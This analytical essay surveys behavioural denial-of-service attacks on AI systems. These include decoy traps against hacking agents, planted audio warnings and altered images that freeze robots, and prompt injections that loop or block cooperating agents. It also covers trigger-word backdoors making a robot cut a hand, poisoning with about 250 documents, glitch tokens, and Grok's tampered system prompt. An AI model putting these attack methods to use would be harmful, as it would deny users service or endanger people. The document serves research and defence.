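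With all nine traps in place, agents achieved at least one objective in 13 of 70 runs, down from 70 of 71 without them. Kimi, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-5.6 Cyber succeeded in 39 of 40 runs without the traps and failed in all 40 with them. The fake report, which described the real targets as canaries, probably caused most of that drop. On its own, it cut the four models' successes from 39 to 2. Some agents believed the report and stopped early, leaving the real weaknesses untouched.

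Other traps delayed the agent but gave no lasting protection. When Tracebit added the encrypted files, GLM 5.3's average time to reach its first objective rose from 4 minutes to 31.2, but it still reached the objective in all ten runs. In another test, GLM identified a decoy service as effectively endless. Tracebit counted 825 pages made up of the same six fragments.

Astra was the hardest to stop. Against all nine traps, it achieved an objective in 8 of 10 runs, but its average run took 81 minutes instead of 9 and cost $21.77 instead of $5.55. The fake report alone helped it reach its objectives sooner. Tracebit has found that more capable models are generally harder to deceive, and expects AI companies to include research like this in their training data soon.

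Of these traps, only the July text stops an agent by forcing a refusal. The encrypted files work by resource exhaustion, since they use up the attacker's time and money and a faster machine would crack them sooner. The fake report gives the agent a false belief, as an integrity attack does.

The October study helps with one weakness in the July results. Its baseline account contained ordinary canaries, and agents still succeeded in 70 of 71 runs. The models and objectives were partly different, but this suggests that an ordinary decoy does little to stop an agent, and that the forbidden text caused most of the effect in July.

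### Whether a defender's decoy counts

A decoy that stops only intruders isn't a behavioural denial-of-service, because breaking into a network is not a legitimate use of an agent. The same text in the same place can be a defence or an attack, depending on who reads it. This distinction has always applied in ordinary network security, where a company can drop traffic from a hacker's computer to defend itself, but making it drop a customer's traffic is a denial of service.

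A refusal helps the attacker when it stops an AI scanner, because the malware remains and may get approved, but it helps the defender when it stops an intruder's agent from taking passwords and files.

Authorised testers are a harder case because they have permission to attack, so their use of AI is legitimate. Suppose a bank hires a security firm to attack its network with AI agents, and a context bomb in one of the bank's decoys stops them. This is not a behavioural denial-of-service, because the bank planted the decoy to stop intruders and hired the firm partly to find out whether its defences work, so it still gets the service it wanted from the test. It would be one if a manager had planted the text to stop the testers from discovering his mistakes, because the bank would then lose the test it had paid for.

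The company's own agents can also run into the decoy. Tracebit argues that this is unlikely, because an intruder's agent tends to read every secret it can find, whereas an agent fixing a fault should open only the one it needs. That seems reasonable for repairs, but an agent making an inventory of the company's passwords would read all of them. Tracebit also suggests choosing text that affects other companies' models but not the one that staff use. This protects the staff, but an intruder using the same model could also read the decoy and carry on.

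If a decoy stops a staff agent, it does so by accident, whereas Kingsbury put the refusal string on his blog to stop Claude, whoever was using it. A secret stored in a private account also has few innocent readers, and the company has good reason to move the decoy once it learns of the problem.

AI companies can't easily fix the problem for scanners without weakening the decoys. If a filter ignored weapons text in material a model was only examining, scanners could finish their work, but an intruder's agent could also read a decoy and continue. A company could instead relax its filters only for security teams it has vetted. Anthropic did this for Tracebit's tests of Opus, but the exemption covered only hacking, so text about biology still stopped the model.

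## Making robots and agents halt or stall

An attacker can stop a chatbot by making it refuse, because all it does is answer. A robot or software agent carries out a series of actions, so an attacker can also deny its service by making it pause, raise a false alarm or repeat a step. For example, a care-home robot fetching a walking frame might halt in the corridor, call a nurse about a nonexistent fault, or keep announcing that it has heard a warning. In each case, the resident is left waiting for the frame.

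*FreezeVLA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that a motionless robot can look as if it is on standby or has finished its task, so staff may be slow to notice a problem and step in. Stopping can also be dangerous, for example during surgery or in traffic. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles, argues that in an emergency inaction can do as much harm as a wrong action. Another survey, *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), calls attacks that halt a robot "denial of action" and separates them from attacks that slow a system down, because the robot stops without doing any extra computation.

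Researchers were studying the problem before language models controlled robots. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) looked for ways to make self-driving cars too cautious, using only ordinary objects such as cardboard boxes and parked bicycles. Their automated tests found nine weaknesses in the planning software of two open-source driving systems, Apollo and Autoware, and seven of these could stop a car permanently. In one case, Apollo added a 40-centimetre safety margin to every obstacle, including those beside the lane, and could wrongly classify an open lane as too narrow. Wan and colleagues called such weaknesses "semantic denial-of-service", four years before Steinberg and Gal used the term for robots. Programmers had written these driving rules by hand, but the cause was similar. The designers had made the system cautious, and an attacker could trigger that caution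 when there was no danger.

### Warnings planted in a robot's audio

Steinberg and Gal simulated a home robot controlled by a language model. For each decision, the model received a computer-generated picture of a household scene, the conversation so far, a task such as fetching a baby's bottle, and a transcript of the microphone audio. It then chose from 25 actions, including picking something up, stopping, and alerting a person.

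The attack added one of 15 short phrases to the transcript: five pleas or orders to stop in English, three orders in Chinese, and seven warnings about hazards such as smoke or an overheating motor. All were in ordinary language, so an attacker would need neither access to the model nor an automated search. Steinberg and Gal tested Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Nano, InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL with seven system prompts. One was an undefended baseline in which the robot trusted what it heard, and the other six added a defensive instruction.

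They also varied how speech reached the model. In the first arrangement, the transcript mixed the owner's commands with all other speech. In the second, it labelled the owner's voice as verified and the planted phrase as unknown. In the third, the owner typed commands and only surrounding speech went into the transcript. Typing was the safest, with hard stops in 2.2% to 3.9% of trials across all phrases and prompts, depending on the model, compared with 4.9% to 14% for the other two arrangements.

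Steinberg and Gal suggest this happens because models trust sensor data more than text, and at one point they say the phrase was in the owner's typed message. But by their own description of the set-up, the phrase stayed in the audio transcript in all three arrangements. The results better fit the explanation that a model may give less weight to overheard speech when its owner's commands arrive separately.

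The study reports hard stops, in which the robot halts, separately from disruption, a broader measure that includes false alarms and mere acknowledgements. When the transcript mixed all speech together, a warning about a gas leak caused more disruption than any other phrase, in 59% of trials, but a hard stop in only 5%. A direct order to the robot to stop caused the most hard stops, at 44%. These figures are averages over all models and prompts, without subtracting the disruption that occurs when there is no attack.

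The warning about the motor caused the most hard stops of any hazard warning. Steinberg and Gal think this is because a camera can't disprove it, whereas the robot can look at the floor for a spill. But a gas leak is also invisible, and that warning rarely caused a hard stop. The appropriate response to each warning may matter more, since a robot with a failing motor should stop, while one warned of a gas leak should tell someone.

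### Different warnings and repeated warnings

Steinberg and Gal then planted two or three phrases at once. The table shows how often each model came to a hard stop with the six strongest phrases.

| Planted in the transcript | Gemini | InternVL | Qwen | GPT-5 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One phrase | 74.2% | 38.3% | 70.0% | 64.6% |
| The same phrase twice | 75.0% | 35.8% | 45.8% | 69.4% |
| Two different phrases | 77.5% | 65.8% | 90.0% | 96.7% |
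| The same phrase three times | 80.0% | 29.2% | 43.3% | 59.4% |
| Three different phrases | 98.3% | 79.2% | 90.0% | 95.6% |

On every model, using different phrases worked better than repeating one, and repetition often weakened the attack. The paper overstates this advantage, claiming in one place that variety is two to four times as effective as repetition and in another that it is two to eight times as effective. The largest ratio in these results is about 2.7.

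Steinberg and Gal attribute the effect to models treating different warnings as corroboration. A shout of "stop" might be a mistake, but a shout followed by a report of a motor fault looks like two pieces of evidence for the same emergency. Safety engineers want systems to reason this way about independent sensors, but a transcript doesn't show that both warnings came from one hidden loudspeaker.

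Steinberg and Gal tested a simpler explanation, that two different phrases give the attacker two chances to find one that works. They compared pairs of stop orders with pairs that combined a stop order and a hazard warning. On its own, a stop order worked 19.5% of the time and a hazard warning 5.2%. If each phrase had an independent chance of working, two orders should succeed in about 35% of trials and a mixed pair in about 24%. Pairs of orders did worse than this, at 28.0%, and mixed pairs did better, at 31.3%, which supports the corroboration theory.

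The models' written reasoning also supports corroboration, which Steinberg and Gal present as a hypothesis. When two different phrases stopped the robot, 63% of the explanations mentioned at least two kinds of signal, compared with 46% when the same phrase was repeated. However, a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones.

Steinberg and Gal also tested four-turn conversations in which the model could see its earlier replies. Qwen halted on 87.0% of the turns that contained an attack, compared with 28.2% in single decisions. They conclude that earlier talk of danger makes a model more likely to stop. But the five strongest phrases had already stopped Qwen in 84% of single decisions, so most of this increase could come from the choice of phrases. InternVL's rate rose more clearly, from 45% in single decisions with those five phrases to 78.2% in conversations. The paper's introduction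 attributes its peak rate of 98.3% to these conversations, but that figure comes from Gemini's test with three different phrases.

### Defensive prompts and real hazards

The next table shows how well each prompt worked against the five strongest phrases. The averages cover all four models, and the figures include disruption that occurs without an attack.

| Instruction in the prompt | Hard stops, average | Any disruption, average | Any disruption, Qwen |
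|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 68% | 72% | 96% |
| Obey only the owner's registered voice | 58% | 70% | 100% |
| Check the warning against the camera | 31% | 50% | 86% |
| Be cautious, but don't halt because of audio alone | 24% | 53% | 100% |
| Reason through four checks first | 22% | 42% | 100% |
| Distrust all audio | 12% | 41% | 98% |
| Wait for three consistent signals | 9% | 41% | 87% |

Qwen's results show why hard stops alone are a poor measure. With no defence, the planted phrases brought it to a hard stop in 84% of trials. Telling it to distrust all audio cut this to 10%. But in another 88% of trials, instead of taking the next step in its task, Qwen chose the "acknowledge" action and reported that it had heard the warning and would ignore it. In total, the robot failed to continue its task in 98% of trials, slightly more than with no defence.

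Qwen also stalled often without an attack, so the net disruption was only 31.5 percentage points. Besides the conflict already mentioned over the baseline behind that figure, another passage in the paper puts Qwen's baseline at just 5% to 25%, which would mean the attack accounted for at least 73 points. It is therefore unclear from the paper how much of the stalling came from the attack and how much from the defence.

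A single acknowledgement is less serious than a hard stop. If a robot needs ten decisions to fetch a bottle, spending one more to acknowledge a warning makes the task take about 10% longer. But if a loudspeaker plays a warning before every decision, the robot may never fetch the bottle. Steinberg and Gal call this an acknowledge loop, but their main tests looked at single decisions and so couldn't show one. The four-turn conversations are better evidence, since Qwen was still disrupted on 70.8% of attacked turns when told to distrust audio.

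Steinberg and Gal conclude that defences change the form of the disruption without removing it. This describes Qwen well, but not every model. Distrusting audio cut Gemini's total disruption from 77% to 5%, and waiting for three signals cut GPT-5 Nano's from 70% to 5%, but checking the camera raised InternVL's hard stops from 45% to 71%.

More seriously, a robot told to distrust audio also usually ignores real danger. Under that prompt, all four models responded to genuine hazards less than 7% of the time, and GPT-5 Nano did so only 0.6% of the time. Such a robot would probably keep working if someone shouted that their hand was trapped. Steinberg and Gal found no prompt that reduced the attacks while preserving the response to real hazards. A false warning can use the same words as a true one, and the model receives only a written transcript, so it can't check whether the voice is the owner's.

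These results come from a simulation in which Steinberg and Gal put the phrases directly into the transcript, without playing them through a loudspeaker, running speech recognition or moving a physical robot. They argue that the model would face the same decision in a real robot, but noise could garble a warning, and separate safety equipment could affect what the robot does. They tested only defences written into the prompt. A system that checks the speaker's voice before transcription, or detects hazards without using the language model, might be able to tell real warnings from false ones.

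### Altered images that freeze a robot

FreezeVLA causes the same paralysis without presenting a reason to stop. It targets vision-language-action models, which take a camera image and an instruction and directly produce a robot's movements as a series of tokens. One of these tokens means "do nothing" or marks the end of a movement. The attack makes tiny changes to the image so that the model produces this token whatever the instruction.

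Wang and colleagues wanted a single image to freeze the robot under many different instructions. For each image, they started with 20 instructions and replaced words with synonyms to find versions that made the robot harder to freeze. They then adjusted the image until it froze the robot under those versions too. They changed no colour value by more than 4 on a scale of 0 to 255.

On four sets of simulated tasks, the images froze OpenVLA in 95.4% of cases, SpatialVLA in 73.3% and π0 in 59.8%, for an average of 76.2%. Random changes of the same size froze OpenVLA in 8.3% of cases and never froze the other two, so the images' specific pattern caused nearly all of the effect. Most of the improvement over simpler attacks came from using many instructions. An image built from 20 varied instructions, without the search for difficult wordings, froze OpenVLA in 93.4% of cases and SpatialVLA in 70.1%.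 The search made more difference on π0, raising the rate from 49.1% to 59.8%.

The same altered image can keep working on a frozen robot because its camera doesn't move, whereas an attack that makes a robot move incorrectly often stops working because the movement changes what the camera sees. But FreezeVLA is much harder to carry out than playing a warning through a loudspeaker, because the attacker needs the model's internal parameters and control over its camera images. Wang and colleagues tested it only in simulation.

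The two attacks also call for different defences. A filter that removed the altered pixels could, in principle, restore the robot's normal operation without making it ignore anything real. False spoken warnings are harder to filter out because people sometimes shout true ones.

### Loops and irrelevant actions in software agents

Software agents can get stuck without an attacker, for example when they misread a result and keep trying the same step. *Breaking Agents* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks intended to make such failures more common. One attack used planted text instructing an agent to keep repeating its last action. Another used text instructing the agent to do something harmless but irrelevant to its task.

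The first tests covered 144 cases in an emulator, where one language model played the part of tools such as email services. Agents running on GPT-3.5 normally failed 15.3% of tasks. The loop attack raised this by 44.1 percentage points to 59.4%, and the irrelevant action raised it by 11.1 points to 26.4%. Results for other models varied widely. Under the loop attack, GPT-4 failed 32.1% of tasks and Claude 2 failed 88.1%, compared with about 10% for each without an attack.

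The emulator figures are a poor guide to what an outsider could do, because the researchers added the text to the user's instruction. They also built two working agents, one for email and one for spreadsheets, and planted the text in messages and files. On the email agent, the loop attack worked in 20% of cases, down from 90% when the text was in the instruction, and the irrelevant-action attack worked in 60%. The spreadsheet agent ignored the planted text every time.

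The attack's effect didn't last, either. In ten tests, an agent that still had an earlier successful attack in memory carried out new instructions normally. Unlike the filter that reacted to Anthropic's refusal test string, these agents could apparently disregard an old instruction unrelated to the new task.

The planted instructions were hard to detect because the actions they called for weren't obviously harmful. When Zhang and colleagues asked the model whether an instruction was harmful or broke the rules, it flagged every attempt to steal data but none of the loops or irrelevant actions. When they asked whether an instruction would cause a malfunction, it flagged 20% of the complete prompts with a loop attack and none of those with an irrelevant action.

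These results are for models from 2024 and earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. They do show that planted text can stop an agent from finishing a task even when the text requests nothing dangerous and the agent doesn't refuse. A newer attack, *OTora* (2026), makes agents spend so long reasoning that they miss deadlines. The task outcome is still correct, so this is resource exhaustion.

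### Blocking that spreads between agents

When agents work together, one agent's output becomes another's input and can contain planted text. Zhang and colleagues tested this by taking control of their spreadsheet agent and having it send results to the email agent. The loop attack disrupted the email agent in 80% of cases, even though the spreadsheet agent had resisted text planted in its files. A fairly robust agent can therefore pass an attack on to a weaker one.

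*CORBA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that keeps spreading by itself. A malicious message makes an agent repeat the same useless response and forward the message to the agents it talks to, which then do the same. The attacker needs to reach only one agent, and cleaning up that agent alone may not help if its neighbours send the message back.

The researchers tested groups of three, five and ten agents built with two open-source frameworks, AutoGen and Camel. They started each trial with a randomly chosen agent and measured the share of agents that ended up blocked. In groups of ten agents running on GPT-4o mini, the attack blocked 79% of agents on AutoGen and 92% on Camel. An older attack, which told agents to repeat an action and get others to repeat it, blocked 52% on AutoGen and 64% on Camel.

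CORBA sometimes did worse than the older attack. With five AutoGen agents running on GPT-3.5, it blocked 22%, while the older attack blocked 74%. In these tests, agents shared their chat history and broadcast messages to the whole group, so an attack could reach everyone without being passed along. The ability to spread should matter more when agents talk only to their neighbours. Consistent with this, CORBA did better than the older attack in all five network shapes tested. In a chain, it blocked 78% to 88% of agents, depending on the model, compared with 43% to 45% for the older attack. It blocked the most agents, 92% to 98%, in a star, where one central agent talks to all the others, and it peaked there in about four turns, compared with about six in a chain.

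These figures don't give the net disruption, because Zhou and colleagues compared CORBA with another attack rather than with agents working normally. They describe CORBA as a way to waste computing power, but they measured only how many agents it blocks and how fast. Like other endless loops, CORBA is a behavioural attack until the messages use up the servers' capacity or the budget. *From Thinker to Society* (2026), a survey of agent security, covers blocked agents and exhausted resources in the same entry and warns of cascade failures, in which a problem at one agent brings down the whole network.

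Agents can also affect each other without passing messages directly if they all depend on one safety guardrail. *From Shield to Target* (2026) tests systems in which a single guardrail checks every message between agents. Text planted through one agent makes the guardrail reason at great length, which delays every agent waiting for its approval. This is mainly resource exhaustion, since a faster guardrail would shorten the wait. Text that made the guardrail block every message would be a behavioural attack.

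### Trigger words for dangerous actions

In October 2026, researchers at Binghamton University in New York attracted attention with a robot that cut a model hand instead of an apple. They had planted a backdoor in the language model that planned the robot's actions. The robot behaved normally when asked to cut an apple, but went for the hand when the request also contained a short trigger word (gHale, 2026, *AI Robots Fall Prey to Trigger Words*). The demonstration used a plastic model knife (Popular Science, *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers*).

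*MuTRAP* (2025) reports a 100% success rate for one trigger word linked to cutting a hand. Without a trigger, the altered model still completed most of its tasks. The paper argues that the threat is realistic because many robotics companies use models trained by someone else.

The attacker wants the robot to injure someone, so this is an attack on the integrity of the robot's plan, not a behavioural denial-of-service. The user doesn't get a sliced apple, but that is a side effect. The same kind of backdoor would count as behavioural denial-of-service if the trigger made the robot stand still so that nobody could use it.

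The researchers also built a defence called PROTEA, which reviews a plan step by step and judges whether each action is safe given the earlier ones. For example, it should stop a robot from throwing away a cardboard box if the robot has already put someone's medicine inside. A check like this looks for dangerous actions, so it could easily miss a plan that has the robot wait.

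## Off-topic and meaningless output

A language model can produce a long response that doesn't answer the user's question. The response may be a string of random words or a clear essay on an unrelated subject. For example, a shop's AI assistant might write a poem when a customer asks about a parcel.

One off-topic reply isn't a denial of service, because a model's output is partly random and the user can ask again. Suppose an assistant goes off topic in 30% of its replies, independently each time. A customer who asks three times has only a 2.7% chance of getting three useless replies. But if the assistant goes off topic because it reads a review that an attacker planted before every answer, the third try will probably fail like the first. Fluent but off-topic output therefore counts as denial of service when the user can't get what they asked for by asking again.

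### A backdoor that produces gibberish

The Binghamton researchers used a backdoor to make a robot do harm, but a backdoor can also make a model produce nonsense. Companies train language models largely on text from the public web, so an attacker could publish doctored pages and wait for a company to collect them. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data. Larger models train on more text, so an attacker targeting one would need to publish an impractical number of pages to reach that percentage.

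Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025). They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. They trained each size of model on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for matching data to model size, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data and ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

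Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens. A model trained on these documents could learn that gibberish follows the trigger. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish partly because they could measure it during training, whereas many other backdoors show up only after a model has learned to follow instructions.

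Souly and colleagues measured the attack's effect by perplexity, which expresses how unpredictable a text is. If a model gives the *N* tokens of a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the perplexity is exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ). A perplexity of 20 means that each token was, on average, as unpredictable to the model as a choice among 20 equally likely ones. They gave each model 300 openings of ordinary documents, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, at which point the text was noticeably degraded.

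With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, yet this more than twentyfold drop did not weaken the attack. This may be because larger models need fewer examples to learn, which would offset the extra clean text.

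The researchers also tried a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German. They continued training a half-trained 6.9-billion-parameter model on different mixtures of clean and poisoned text. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the training data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. A customer who reads only English couldn't use even a correct German reply without translating it, so this backdoor could also deny service, though less thoroughly than gibberish.

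The figure of 250 is easy to apply too broadly. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, while Meta had released one with 70 billion in 2024. Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. The poisoned models also hadn't been trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, a step companies normally take before release. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive that training.

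An earlier study, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), tested whether poisoning survives alignment training. It poisoned 0.1% of the training data and then put the models through alignment training. When the trigger was present, the finished models still produced gibberish for up to 100% of prompts. Without it, they behaved like unpoisoned models. But 0.1% is far more than 250 documents. In the training data of Souly and colleagues' largest model, it would be about 155,000 documents of the length they used. Neither study shows that 250 documents can make a finished chat assistant produce gibberish.

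An attacker would also have to get the trigger into other people's conversations. He could plant it in a document that an assistant retrieves, or choose a trigger that people type anyway, such as the name of a rival's product. Everyone who asked about the product would then get gibberish, even if they asked again, which would meet all four conditions of a behavioural denial-of-service. However, a product name also appears in ordinary training text, which teaches the model to respond to it normally, so such a trigger might require more poisoned documents than an invented phrase.

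Poisoning can make answers too long as well as incoherent. Gao and colleagues used it to make GPT-4o repeat itself until it reached its output limit.

### Words that a model hardly saw in training

Some models produce nonsense in response to particular strings, which researchers call glitch tokens, even though nobody trained them to. Vauban's software documentation, *Tokenizer Embedding Analysis*, traces the discovery to Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins, who reported in 2023 that the string "SolidGoldMagikarp" disrupted GPT-3.

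They come from a mismatch between the text used to build a model's tokenizer and the text used to train the model. The tokenizer is a program that splits text into tokens before the model reads it. Developers usually build its vocabulary from a large sample of text, starting with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merging pairs that often occur together, so a string that is common in the sample ends up as one token. They then train the model, often on different text. If the string is rare in that text, the model has few examples from which to learn what the token means, and the numbers that represent the token inside the model may stay close to their random starting values.

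In *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior*, the programmer Simon Willison described a case that fits this explanation. When users asked GPT-4 to repeat a particular token, it wrote "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL" instead. The token was probably the username of a Reddit member who had posted more than 163,000 times in a forum devoted to counting, and it had presumably been common in older training data. By the following year, Li et al. (2024) had collected 7,895 glitch tokens from ten models, three of them commercial, in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*.

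Newer models still have glitch tokens, although the number depends heavily on the definition. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested every token in the vocabularies of ten open models. They asked each model to repeat the token, spell it and count its characters, and called it a glitch token if the model failed any of these tasks. Between 11.9% and 19.5% of tokens failed. A token that fails doesn't necessarily cause meaningless output, because a model can understand a word and still miscount its letters. Depending on the model, 15% to 29% of the flagged tokens failed only the counting task.

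Their tests on practical tasks are better evidence of the harm to users. Tang and colleagues tested five models by putting 2,000 flagged tokens into questions about named things, passages to copy and pieces of code to complete. The models got 45.2% of these tasks right. When the researchers split the same text into different tokens, accuracy rose to 67.8%. Since the text hadn't changed, the original tokens must have caused many of the errors.

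In one example, a model gave a sensible description of a web icon library when the library's name contained a space. Without the space, the name became a glitch token, and the model described a game about building forts. If someone had planted the token, this would be an integrity attack on users who believed the answer and a denial of service for users who noticed the mistake but kept getting the same answer.

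Tang and colleagues write that the problem persists in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, but their evidence for the last two is weak. For GPT-6 they cite a user's bug report about endless repetition. The Opus 5 input consists of ordinary words and punctuation, so its effect must have another cause.

Tang and colleagues repaired glitch tokens most effectively by leaving the tokenizer alone and replacing each glitch token in the tokenized input with smaller tokens that spell the same text. This fixed 85.1% of glitch tokens on average and broke no normal ones. They also tried stopping the tokenizer from forming the faulty tokens. On two models, this fixed 37% and 41% of the glitch tokens but increased the total number of failing tokens, because the tokenizer had been using the faulty pieces to build longer, normal words, which then failed too.

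Glitch tokens would usually make a weak behavioural denial-of-service attack. A planted token may garble one name and leave the rest of the answer intact, which would mainly affect people who needed that name. Vauban's developers warn that a badly chosen token can make a model produce random noise, but their tests included a very small model with half a billion parameters. The users who asked GPT-4 to repeat a strange username were experimenting in their own sessions and lost no answer they needed. If a company's product name happened to be a glitch token, the problem would be a fault rather than an attack, unless somebody had put the name in the company's records to stop the assistant from answering.

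### Messages that look like unfinished documents

In July 2026, users found that Claude Opus 5 sometimes responded to a nearly empty message with a long, unrelated document. *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026), a forum post, describes one such message, which refers to some text but doesn't include any. The poster at first thought Claude was revealing other people's prompts, then decided it was treating the message as an incomplete prompt and filling in the rest.

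A hobbyist tested a related input, a scrap of formatting with no words, in 649 requests through Amazon's cloud platform and 720 through Anthropic's own interface. *I sent Claude Opus 5* (Austin's Nerdy Things) reports that the responses included stories, essays, technical specifications and invented interviews, many of them about mapmakers. Ten identical requests produced responses ranging from 17 to 4,867 tokens.

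The tests support the explanation in the forum post. When the hobbyist sent a document header that broke off after a word, Claude sometimes began its reply with letters that turned that word into a longer one. It could do this only if it was continuing the user's text. When he cut off an ordinary sentence partway through a word, Claude noted in all 12 tries that the message seemed incomplete. Claude apparently needed some sign that the text was a document before it would continue it. The results call for some caution because Claude itself ran the tests and drafted the analysis, although a second AI model reviewed the findings and the hobbyist dropped two of them as a result.

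The effect largely depended on the system prompt. Without one, Claude wrote a document in 7 to 10 of 12 tries. A general instruction to be a helpful assistant made little difference, but a line saying that Claude was chatting with a user stopped the effect in all 24 tries. The hobbyist's conclusion that ordinary chatbots were safe was a little too confident, because one commenter on the forum post got the effect about 70% of the time in Anthropic's own chat program with slightly different wording. Another commenter couldn't reproduce it there in more than 30 tries, and a third said that Anthropic had patched it.

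In the same tests, about 10.7% of the requests sent directly to Anthropic also ended in refusals, mostly when the input looked like an unfinished document. In the oddest case, which an operator would have little chance of predicting, Claude's filter blocked a harmless, incomplete title for a maintenance log in all 12 tries, but never blocked the title without its number.

None of this was a behavioural denial-of-service attack, because a person who sends a blank message hasn't asked for anything. An attacker would have to make the model respond to such input instead of another person's question. The hobbyist didn't test this, and it might be difficult, since a clear question gives the model something to answer.

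### Answers that drift to one subject

The output can also be coherent but off-topic. In May 2024, Anthropic let the public try Golden Gate Claude for a day. Its researchers had found a feature, a pattern of activity inside the model, that responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. They turned this feature up far beyond its normal level, and the model brought up the bridge in almost every response. When asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll.

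This was a demonstration, and users chose the altered model knowing what it was. Ordinary Claude remained available, so nobody lost a service. But someone with access to a deployed model's internals could secretly alter it in the same way. Users would lose their answers because of how the model responded to their questions, which meets the fourth condition even though the attacker planted no text. Clearing the conversation or the document collection wouldn't undo the change.

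Attackers don't normally have such access. They usually pull a model off topic by giving it new instructions, as Twitter users did in September 2022 with a bot belonging to remoteli.io, a remote job site. Ars Technica's *Twitter pranksters derail GPT-3 bot with newly discovered “prompt injection” hack* (2022) describes how they made it repeat ridiculous and embarrassing phrases. The bot ran on GPT-3 and, according to Willison, automatically replied to any mention of remote work. In Willison's favourite example, it threatened to overthrow the president if he didn't support remote work. The Decoder reported that users also got the bot to reveal its original instructions, which were to respond positively about remote work and to write as "we".

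The pranksters acted deliberately, and the bot was running normally. But each prankster got the reply he wanted, and his tweet changed only the bot's answer to him. Other people who mentioned remote work could still get ordinary replies. The case therefore fails the third condition and is misuse, like the shopper who talks an assistant into writing him poems. The pranks also harmed the company, because its own account was publishing threats and nonsense. Taking the bot offline to prevent this would have denied ordinary users the service, but a prankster who wanted more silly replies is unlikely to have intended that.

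### Grok and South Africa

For a few hours on 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, added claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa to unrelated replies to users across Musk's social network, X. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes one exchange in which a baseball podcast asked for the player Gunnar Henderson's statistics. Grok answered the question, then continued with a monologue about attacks on white farmers.

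xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company blamed an employee, according to Arab News' *Elon Musk’s AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa’s racial politics was ‘unauthorized’* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) adds that whoever made the change had bypassed the company's normal review of prompts, and that xAI had since reversed it. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February.

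Grok gave a different account. When a user asked why it was obsessed with the subject, Grok replied that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the subject, as SpaceDaily reported. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is usually weak evidence, but Grok's system prompt was part of its context, so it could have been describing an instruction it had just read. The two accounts agree that the prompt caused the replies, but nobody outside xAI can check whether anyone had approved the change. To prevent a repeat, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, as IT-Online reported, and to set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

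An altered system prompt can do more damage than a planted document, which takes effect only when the system retrieves it. The operator sends the system prompt with every request, so a user can't escape it by rewording a question or starting a new conversation.

Two of the four conditions clearly hold for Grok, since it was running normally and went off topic because of text in its context. If xAI's account is right, someone changed the prompt deliberately, but that person may only have wanted to spread a message. The loss of service is also doubtful. The podcast got its baseball statistics, followed by an unrequested monologue, much like the assistant that gives the correct delivery date and then adds a poem. Any user who got only the monologue would have lost the answer, and asking again might have produced another monologue.

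### Whether the aim or the effect decides

Unlike a prank or an experiment, the Grok case raises the problem that people who use an assistant to spread propaganda may also stop its users from getting answers, even if they only want those users to read their message. Suppose a council's assistant answers residents' questions about parking and bin collections. A campaigner who wants votes, and doesn't care whether the service works, edits a page that the assistant reads before every reply. The assistant then responds to every question with a speech about the local election.

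There are good reasons to classify this by its effect rather than by the attacker's motive. A resident who wants to know when to put her bin out gets no answer, whatever the campaigner intended. The council's staff can count the unanswered questions on the first morning but may never learn who edited the page or why, and an attacker can always claim a harmless motive. In Grok's case, xAI blamed an employee without explaining what the employee wanted. Classifying by motive could also put two outages with the same cause and the same victims under different headings.

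The argument for classifying the attack by its aim is that the aim helps predict what the attacker is likely to do next. A propagandist needs an audience, and residents will stop using an assistant that never answers them. If he notices this, he has a reason to rewrite his text so that the assistant answers the question before adding the speech. A saboteur would instead try to block any answers that still got through. The council therefore needs to prepare for a different attack in each case. Calling the speech a denial of service could also distract from the more serious harm that residents may believe false claims about the election.

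Both arguments are partly right, but aim and effect are closer than either implies. The definition covers an attacker who stops a system as a means to something else, so the campaigner's attack qualifies if he meant to replace the answers, even though he ultimately wants votes. If he instructs the assistant in his text to give the speech instead of answering, this is a behavioural denial-of-service. It is also an integrity attack if residents believe falsehoods in the speech.

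If the text tells the assistant to add the speech after its answer, and the model leaves the answer out by mistake, the campaigner didn't intend the loss. His act is propaganda that accidentally caused an outage. If he later sees that residents are getting no answers and leaves the text in place because the speech is getting read, he is knowingly using the loss to spread his message, and it is reasonable to count the loss as intended from then on.

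This approach is practical because an investigator can often read the planted text even when its author is unknown. The wording isn't conclusive, since a careful saboteur could disguise the text as a badly written advertisement, but it is better evidence than a guess about the author's politics.

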